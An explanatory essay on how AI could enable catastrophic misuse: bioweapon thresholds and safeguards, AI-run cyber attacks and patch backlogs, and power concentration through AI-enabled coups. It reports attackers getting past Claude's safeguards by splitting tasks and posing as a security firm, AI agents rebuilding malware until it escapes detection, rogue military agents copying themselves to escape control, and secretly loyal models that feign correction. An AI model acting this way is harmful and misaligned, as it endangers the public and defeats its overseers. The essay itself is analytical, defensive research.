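Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model met this threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a team of experts with moderate resources cause a catastrophe far worse than Covid-19. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company had updated CB-2 by August.

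CB-1 is the threshold that matters for people with little skill. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos Preview had reached it, but applied the safeguards anyway. It then treated Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and judged that Mythos 5.1 does have them. It has not placed any of these models, or Mythos 5.2, above CB-2, but it called the decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed its mind.

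OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards in 2025 because, according to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. But no laboratory trial has shown a novice making a weapon with AI, and nobody will run one because it would be too dangerous. The thresholds for tightening safeguards therefore depend on judgement, and companies have good reason to act before they are certain.

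The safeguards mostly consist of special access for approved scientists and filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 to the public as Fable 5.2, which redirects most biology research requests to a weaker model. Life scientists can apply for the less restricted version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind also vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

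Outside testers have found weaknesses in AI models' protections. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 per cent of the AI users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, though this does not necessarily mean it was easy. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot that volunteered details of a possible attack. The company added protections that he considered insufficient, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The companies replied that such answers draw on public information and do not enable real-world harm.

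SecureBio had a more encouraging experience with GPT-6.2 Astra. With the external filters off, an early version refused only 2 per cent of requests for help getting around the checks on DNA orders, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every time. The versions with full protections had always refused. The model's own refusals matter because users sometimes find ways past the external filters, and companies switch the filters off for trusted customers.

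Filters also hinder ordinary science. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models respond to hazardous and harmless biology questions. One Anthropic model answered only about 37 per cent of the harmless questions in October 2026 and 57 per cent in early November. A company's filters offer no protection once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards.

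### DNA orders and other barriers

Biosecurity experts see companies that make DNA to order as an important checkpoint because they can refuse suspicious requests, but the checkpoint has not been reliable. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent a test order to 38 providers, 36 filled it. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts met with "tempered praise", according to a Homeland Security News Wire summary of a Science article.

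AI could also weaken the screening of DNA orders. On SecureBio's test of whether a model can evade the screening software, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored about 70 per cent, slightly less than its predecessor. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview could produce designs that worked or designs that passed the screening, but not designs that reliably did both. DNA companies can also check who is ordering and why, and those checks are harder to evade with clever design.

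Sceptics emphasise that an attack has several stages and each can fail. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argues that AI helps substantially with research and planning, but most of the remaining work is physical. An attacker has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and deliver the weapon. If each of seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that all succeed is less than 1 per cent. The Active Site trial covered only some of the laboratory work and none of the delivery.

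This is a strong argument against expecting a chatbot alone to make someone dangerous. If AI made one of the seven steps certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, to about 1.6 per cent. Modest help at every step is more worrying, because raising each step's chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent would increase the overall chance to about 8 per cent, more than ten times the original figure. The calculation also assumes one try at each step. With two independent tries at each, the overall chance would be about 13 per cent even without AI. Laboratory work often allows second attempts, although they take time and money and give the police more opportunities to notice.

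*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a reply to the sceptics from SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The Active Site trial partly supports this argument. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to do it within eight weeks. But very few completed all the core tasks, which suggests that some laboratory skills are much harder to learn than others.

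Attackers may also avoid some of the manual laboratory work. According to SFist, people can already outsource parts of it to commercial laboratories, and chatbots can help coordinate the work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model could carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. If machines take over more of the physical work, a person's lack of manual skill will matter less. Delivery is also less of an obstacle with a contagious germ than with one that affects only the people directly exposed to it.

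How much AI adds to the overall risk depends on how likely an attack was to succeed before. In the formula p = w × c × f, AI mainly raises c, the chance that an attempt is competent. If it multiplied c by 1.4, the increase Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, the risk from people already willing to try would rise by 40 per cent. That would add little to the overall risk if almost none of them were competent to begin with. AI could also raise w by encouraging people who would otherwise have thought the task beyond them. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

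Some violent groups use AI. The Irish Times cites University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including to design explosive devices. Such a group is already familiar with explosives, so this is only weak evidence that it could build biological weapons with AI's help.

AI may be more dangerous when used by someone with a little training than by a complete beginner. A person with a biology degree and some laboratory experience can ask better questions, recognise bad advice and carry out more of the good advice. There are far fewer such people than the billions with no training, but they have much less to learn. The Active Site trial excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant experience, so its result does not apply to them.

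## Cyber attacks with AI and whether defenders keep up

A hacker can do nearly all the work on a computer, where AI is most useful, while someone who wants to start an epidemic also needs materials and hands-on skill. But defenders work on computers too, often with the same AI models, so AI could help them as much as it helps attackers, or more.

### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

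In computer security, the term "offence–defence balance" has several meanings, including how tempting it is to attack, how much each side spends and how much damage attacks do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists these meanings and suggests that finding ways to help defenders matters more than working out which side is ahead.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides invest more, this often favours attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a wall along half a border does little good if the attacker can go round it, but doubling its length closes the gap. France had not extended the fortifications of the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this in 1940.

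Something similar may happen with software. A "zero-day" is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers do not. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a system has N flaws, of which the attackers find A and the defenders find D. Each side finds a random selection, so the chance that the defenders have missed any particular flaw is 1 − D/N. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

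S = A × (1 − D/N)

as long as neither A nor D is larger than N.

Suppose there are ten flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them equally hard. If each side finds one, the attackers have 0.9 zero-days on average, because the two sides have probably found different flaws. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. It falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine, and to zero if each finds all ten.

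But one flaw may be enough for a break-in. If each side finds five of the ten, the chance that the attackers have at least one zero-day is over 99 per cent. If each finds nine, the chance is still 90 per cent. So where a single flaw is enough, defenders gain little until they have found almost all the flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that programmers add no new flaws during the search, and that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other side finds. The first assumption makes defense look easier than it is, because defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The second may make defense look harder than it is, because attackers and defenders using similar AI tools may well find the same flaws, which would leave attackers with fewer zero-days.

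The model also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders have found it. In practice, someone has to write a fix (a "patch") and everyone who uses the software has to install it. If both sides find all ten flaws but the defenders have fixed only two, attackers can still use eight. AI that finds flaws faster can therefore make software less safe until repairs catch up.

Defenders can also catch intruders who get in. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several defences undetected, and finds that their success depends heavily on how fast they move relative to defenders. Suppose there are ten defences. If attackers get past a defence as quickly as defenders detect them, they have a one in two chance of getting past each defence undetected and about a one in 1,000 chance of getting past all ten. If attackers become twice as fast, those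 chances rise to two in three and about one in 58. Defenders can slow attackers down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

### What attackers have done with AI

Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies that monitor their own products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay.

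The best-known case came three months later. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected that September and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. To get round Claude's safeguards, the hackers split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretended to work for a legitimate security firm.

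People chose the targets and built the system that ran the attacks. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing passwords and presenting public information as stolen secrets. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyber attack without substantial human intervention. But the human decisions may have mattered more than their share of the work suggests.

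Few attackers worked this way at the time. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users had asked for help with preparation, such as writing malicious software, and only 6.5 per cent had used AI to move through a victim's network after breaking in. But the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also chose accounts they had detailed information on, so the figures may not represent attackers in general.

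Attacks in which AI acted more autonomously had spread by the period covered in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), December 2025 to August 2026. One group, whose activity matched public reports about the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. The group stole software for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

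The same publication describes criminals suspected of working with the ShinyHunters collective, which steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held the records of tens of millions of passengers. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, since individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. These cases are much stronger evidence that AI can replace skill than anything researchers have found in biology, although Anthropic chose the most notable ones and does not present them as typical.

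Google has seen a similar change. In May 2026, its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had, for the first time, found zero-day attack code that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use the code widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that. In September, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google described a criminal who used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

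In November, Google reported that it had for the first time seen an attacker automate both finding and exploiting flaws (Kumari, *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*). The system studied software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then attacked computers that had not yet installed the updates. The evidence came from a server that the operator had left exposed, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told the Hindustan Times that attackers still mostly use known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale (*Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*).

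The damage in these cases was spying, theft and extortion. None of the attackers is known to have killed anyone or shut down a country's essential services.

### Giving defenders the strongest model first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic did not release it to the public, because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Early access mattered for open-source software, whose code anybody can read and reuse. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* explains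 that hospitals, banks and telephone companies all depend on this software, but its maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of AI-generated bug reports.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the newer model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

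Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. It flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. By late May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were both real and serious.

Restricting the model seems to have kept it away from attackers for a while. Anthropic's misuse cases up to August 2026 involved its weaker models, apart from one in which someone tried to copy a stronger model's abilities. These are only the cases that Anthropic detected, and attackers could still use other companies' models.

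### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects and knew of only 97 fixes (Openwall, 2026). The security company Tuskira calculated that Anthropic was finding about 25 confirmed flaws a day while maintainers were fixing 1.5, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Maintainers usually acknowledged a report within hours, but some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

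A fix does not protect anybody until they install it. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report of a flaw and a typical company installing the fix, partly because companies first have to check that it doesn't break anything else. The danger can increase during this time, because a published fix can help attackers find the flaw.

Critics doubt that Glasswing has achieved much. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic sensibly withholds details so that attackers cannot use them before a fix exists, but this makes its claims hard to check.

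By November the list had grown to 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed. The researcher Patrick Garrity called this a "staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The comparison is partly unfair because the larger number includes possible flaws that nobody has checked, and neither number covers what the partners found and fixed in their own software. Garrity also counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number on its list of fixes. He takes a jump in findings labelled as duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, but Anthropic (2026) uses that label for flaws it found twice itself.

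Still, Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between early September and early November, while adding nearly 12,000 findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six flaws, all of low severity. Some of the backlog may therefore not be worth fixing.

Companies that repair their own software have done better. Google's Chrome team fixed 1,072 bugs in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In three weeks, business customers used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. These organisations have paid staff and can change their software without waiting for a volunteer. AI can also write fixes, and in November one part of the Linux operating system was receiving more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports. Linus Torvalds,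 who created Linux, thought most other parts had not reached that point but that this might be starting to change.

Rushed repairs cause new problems. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Outages that month at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration suggested that hurried patching was breaking systems.

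Attackers have used few of the flaws that AI has found. In *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, Joos (2026) reports another count by Garrity, who traced 1,061 flaws published in the first half of 2026 to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3 per cent), which is about the usual rate, but the typical time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack had fallen from 120 days to 80. Many companies that take months to install a fix will be exposed when the attacks start. The danger therefore depends less on how many flaws remain unfixed than on whether the few that attackers choose are fixed in time.

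### The adaptation period

Holding back a model only delays the spread of its capabilities. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, are only months behind the best models. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because trying to stop the spread permanently would probably fail.

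In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues write that society can prepare by making harmful uses less likely, stopping them from causing harm, or limiting the damage afterwards. For cyber attacks, this could mean prosecuting criminals, patching software and keeping backups that attackers cannot reach.

A head start helps defenders only if they use it. If the strongest model gives them six months and a company takes five months to install a fix, someone has to find the flaw in the first month. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the eventual advantage for defenders that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe depends on companies investing in defence. A large bank can hire people to install patches, as Bank of America did when it brought in 1,000 contractors. A small hospital with old equipment may not be able to, and it will become an easier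 target as AI makes each attack cheaper.

Defenders could keep some advantage after the capability spreads, because by then they may have an even better model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that this advantage shrinks when a field approaches a limit on performance. Once the best model is hardly better than the one attackers have, the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence.

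### Speeding up defence

People can try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, instead of slowing all technology down. For example, they could develop vaccines before engineered viruses. Bostrom called this differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risk. It is easier to accept than Joy's relinquishment because it only requires the protection to come first, and doesn't require everyone to give up a technology forever.

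Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). This means speeding up technologies that make attacks harder, such as secure software and better protection against airborne disease. He particularly favours defences that people can use without depending on a central authority, because he fears concentrated power as well as destructive individuals.

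Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws for Mozilla would find them for a criminal too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up attacks, and that policymakers have to weigh both effects in advance. Project Glasswing tries to limit this risk by controlling who uses the technology first. That can work for a few months, but it lets a private company decide who counts as a defender. Some tools, such as programming languages that rule out common kinds of flaw, are more clearly defensive, and it makes sense to support them whatever happens to the strongest models.

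### Why computers may be easier to defend than bodies

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument depends on defenders being able to cover nearly everything an attacker could target. This may be possible for software. A program has a limited number of flaws at any time, and its developers can search for them before release. They can copy a fix to millions of machines almost for free, and they can also rewrite the whole program.

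Nobody can rewrite the human body in this way, and a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections. Sotos noted that it may also be useless against the next germ. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* says that a very capable AI model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. General protections such as clean indoor air work against many germs, but cleaning the air would mean installing equipment in a great many buildings.

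The contrast is weaker for the computers that run power stations, water systems and factories. Operators often cannot switch them off to install a fix, and some use equipment that its makers no longer support. Failures of these systems are also the most likely to kill people.

### Whether a cyber attack could be catastrophic

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect states to build AI agents that attack electricity, water and fuel supplies, because the threat of mass civilian deaths gives a state power over its enemies. Smaller states might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed their government. Fear of falling behind could lead states to deploy such agents before testing them properly.

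If one of these agents escaped control, it might copy itself to computers around the world and spread its parts among them. A drone eventually runs out of fuel, but defenders would have to find every copy of the agent, since any that survived could rebuild the rest. Dubber and Lazar worry mainly about an agent that nobody controls any longer, but a government could use the same weapon deliberately.

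Dubber and Lazar consider the objection that AI agents are too unreliable to work without people. They reply that computer networks are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, and that even simple programs have done great damage. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms spread worldwide in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage, although neither could adapt to what it found. The objection has also weakened since they wrote, because AI agents now carry out most stages of some real attacks.

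Dubber and Lazar also dispute the objection that large AI models would be easy to notice as they copied themselves, pointing out that hackers have stolen hundreds of gigabytes of data without prompt detection. But running one model across many unreliable computers is harder than moving files, and they accept that delays and limited bandwidth would make an agent run this way slower and easier to spot. They also doubt that a treaty could prevent these weapons, because states can develop them cheaply and in secret.

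The worms are a less convincing precedent for mass death. Their fourteen billion dollars of damage was less than 0.02 per cent of the world's economic output in 2017, whereas Bostrom's threshold for devastation is a fall in output of more than half that lasts longer than a decade. Dubber and Lazar define catastrophe more loosely. The lower end of their definition includes the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people.

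To kill millions, attackers would probably have to cut off power or water across a large area for weeks or months. Operators may be able to restart a system that has been turned off, run it by hand or restore it from backups, so attackers would have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, or keep breaking in faster than people could recover. They would also have to do this in many places with different equipment. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls, separated networks and records that do not depend on computers, all of which would make such an attack harder even if the attackers had excellent AI.

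The risk also depends on attackers' motives. Criminals want victims who can pay, and spies want access that nobody notices. A state at war might want to cause a long blackout, but it would have to consider retaliation and might damage systems that it also relies on. These concerns would not deter a group like Aum Shinrikyo, but no group outside government has shown that it can keep essential services down for a long time.

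A cyber attack that kills millions therefore seems possible but much less likely than one that causes enormous financial damage. The greatest danger probably comes from states, during a war or through a weapon that escapes their control. AI could eventually give small groups the same ability, especially if the operators of power and water systems remain slow to repair them.

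## How a few holders of powerful AI could cause catastrophe

Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have, mostly with simple technology. They needed many soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and sometimes these people refused. The main fear about a ruler or company controlling powerful AI is that the AI could carry out such orders instead, removing the need for people who might refuse.

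### What governments and terrorists have done so far

The deadliest case is probably the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, between 1958 and 1962. Mao's government took grain from the countryside on the basis of wildly inflated harvest reports, and kept taking it after people began to starve. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 55 million, with many near 30 million. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews and millions of other people. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians, about a fifth of the population or more, in under four years.

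In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments had murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He later raised the figure to 262 million for the whole century, partly because he had come to regard Mao's famine as deliberate. Many historians think his numbers are much too high. He blamed Stalin's rule for about 43 million deaths. But the historian Timothy Snyder, using archives that opened after the Soviet Union fell, counts about six million deliberate killings, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps.

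The Global Terrorism Database, which University of Maryland researchers compile from news reports, lists a little over 400,000 deaths worldwide from 1970 to 2017, including those of attackers. The lowest figures above for Stalin, the Holocaust and Mao's famine total 27 million, more than 60 times as many. The comparison is rough, because the database starts late and misses unreported attacks, and a famine is not the same as a massacre. But these problems are too small to explain the difference.

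Governments have killed far more people than terrorists partly because they had armies, railways and control of the food supply, so this record is weak evidence of what terrorists would do with better weapons. Nor does it show that governments are likely to destroy civilisation. Mao's famine killed about 1 per cent of the world's population, far below the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of devastation.

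Much of the killing was deliberate, but unchecked rulers also caused mass deaths through bad policy. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because elections and a free press force a government to act when one threatens. In 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward, and other officials learned to keep quiet.

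### Two nuclear alarms

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and could not tell whether war had started. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the exhausted captain ordered his men to prepare a torpedo with a nuclear warhead, which the Americans did not know he had. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on the submarine, helped talk him out of it. Others doubt that the captain meant to fire.

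On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. It had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the world came to war.

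A good AI system might have recognised that clouds had caused the false alarm, so replacing Petrov with a machine would not necessarily have made war more likely. On B-59, however, the safeguard was a person who could argue with the captain, and a system that simply carried out the captain's orders would have removed it.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Dictators depend on the people around them, who are also the most likely to overthrow them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two thirds of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed about one in ten.

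People who want to seize power need helpers too. In August 1991, a group that included the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB tried to take over in Moscow. Elite units balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Large projects have needed large workforces. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. The organisers have to convince these people that the project is at least acceptable. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that she expects this limit to disappear. A small group could then do things that most people find abhorrent, because AI systems would do the work.

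Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each has a 95 per cent chance of going along with it, and one refusal is enough to expose it. The plot then has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret. If AI can replace all but three of the people, that chance rises to about 86 per cent.

An army of a million soldiers will include many who might refuse to shoot civilians, but a million copies of one AI model will mostly behave alike. This could also work against the plotters, since if one copy refuses such an order, the others may too.

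### How a coup with AI could work

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three developments that could let a small group seize a government: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and exclusive access to the strongest AI.

AI that is openly loyal to one person would suit someone who already holds office. An army might replace soldiers and planners with AI because its rivals are doing the same. If developers train these systems to obey the president rather than the law, he could use them to stay in power after losing an election. Officers who might have refused to help him would no longer be involved.

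Someone without the authority to give such orders could build secret loyalty into a model instead. An AI company's chief executive, or a foreign spy inside the company, could train a model that appears to work normally but secretly serves him. The government might then install the model throughout its armed forces.

Exclusive access becomes more likely if AI can do AI research. Each model would help build a better one, so a company with a small lead might pull far ahead. A few executives or officials could then be the only people with AI good enough to plan a takeover, design new weapons or break into other people's military systems.

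These developments could combine. A company might keep its best model to itself, use it to hide loyalties in the models it sells to the army, and wait until the army depends on them. The plotters would not have to control every unit. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the armed forces not to intervene.

It also notes that armies have good reason to test such systems carefully, though fear of a rival could lead them to rush. Anyone who captured one government, even the most powerful, would still be far from controlling the world.

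### Losing power without a coup

Power could also become concentrated without anyone breaking the law. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates its own research in 2029. The American government responds by putting all AI development under a council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032, AI companies provide most of the government's tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, but gives up when the council's economic models predict that blocking it would be disastrous. The council's AI systems all run on Apex's technology and subtly favour the company. Citizens' own AI advisers defend the merger when asked about it.

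The problem in this story arises partly because the government no longer needs its citizens' work. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, since citizens pay taxes and can go on strike. Hadshar compares a state funded by AI revenue to an autocracy funded by oil. She imagines that elections might continue, with parties competing to offer the best handouts, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

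The other cause is that people rely on AI to understand events. If events move too fast to follow without AI, whoever controls it can influence what journalists, judges and voters notice.

The argument depends on AI replacing most human work. Hadshar told Qureshi in December 2025 that if AI stopped improving, she would worry only about moderate concentration of power, of the kind history has seen before. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the best agents still fall short of human professionals on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Voters in a rich democracy who lost their jobs would also still have the power to vote for a party that promised to break up the AI companies. For a few people to take control anyway, voters would have to fail to see the need for this, or the party they elected would have to be unable to do it.

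### Hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular person or state, the "principal", without its users, operators or auditors knowing. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also requires that someone caused this intentionally. The simplest secretly loyal model responds to a particular trigger with one fixed action. The most sophisticated kind looks for any opportunity to help its principal and works out for itself what to do.

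There is already some evidence that this is possible. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can train secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that "black-box" audits, in which the auditor sees only what the model writes, fail to detect them. They also mention a publicly available frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This fits press reports from July 2025 that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions on such questions. The company said the model had inferred that its maker's views were relevant. If so, the model was biased, but nobody had deliberately trained a loyalty into it.

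In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Dave Banerjee (2026) argues that a secret loyalty is dangerous only if the model learns the intended loyalty, hides it, and is capable enough to do something useful with it. The model might learn a broader loyalty than intended. For example, if North Korea tried to make a model lean towards its views on sanctions, the model might come to support dictators in general, which would make the loyalty easier to detect. But two experiments Banerjee cites produced the intended loyalty without such side effects.

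Banerjee expects the danger to start when AI can train its own successors. A model loyal to an attacker could then pass that loyalty to its successors until one had enough influence to act. The loyalty would have to survive later training, so the attacker would need a model that resists correction, perhaps by pretending to have changed.

Banerjee nevertheless thinks that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than aims that an AI develops by accident. Defenders can plant loyalties in their own models and learn what traces they leave. They can also look for the attacker's instructions, which a human probably has to write in ordinary language. They can test whether a model is loyal to particular people. Perhaps 25 people are the highest priority for these tests, or up to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to a leading company's training systems. Investigators who catch an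 attacker can stop that person from trying again. A loyalty planted in one company's models probably won't exist in another's, so a government can use models from several companies to check each other.

These defences work best against junior employees, but Banerjee worries most about company leaders and governments. A chief executive may be able to avoid the monitoring, and a company can't fire a foreign intelligence service as it could an employee. Checking one company's model against another's also fails if one company is far ahead, a situation Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

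### Amodei's tools of autocracy

Amodei thinks autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, since most people will refuse some of them. He describes four tools that could remove this limit.

Fully autonomous weapons are the most direct threat. Millions of drones under AI control could defeat a foreign army or follow every citizen at home. AI surveillance could read all electronic communication and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. For propaganda, a personal AI assistant could use what it has learned about someone over years to gradually change their opinions. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could advise a ruler how to use the other three.

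Governments already use AI for surveillance, and drone warfare is common, though armies do not yet have anything like the swarms Amodei imagines. The most speculative of his claims is that AI could brainwash most people. He bases it on cases in which chatbots have drawn people into delusions or romantic attachments, but these people may be unusually susceptible, and a chatbot that strengthens a delusion cannot necessarily instill a chosen belief.

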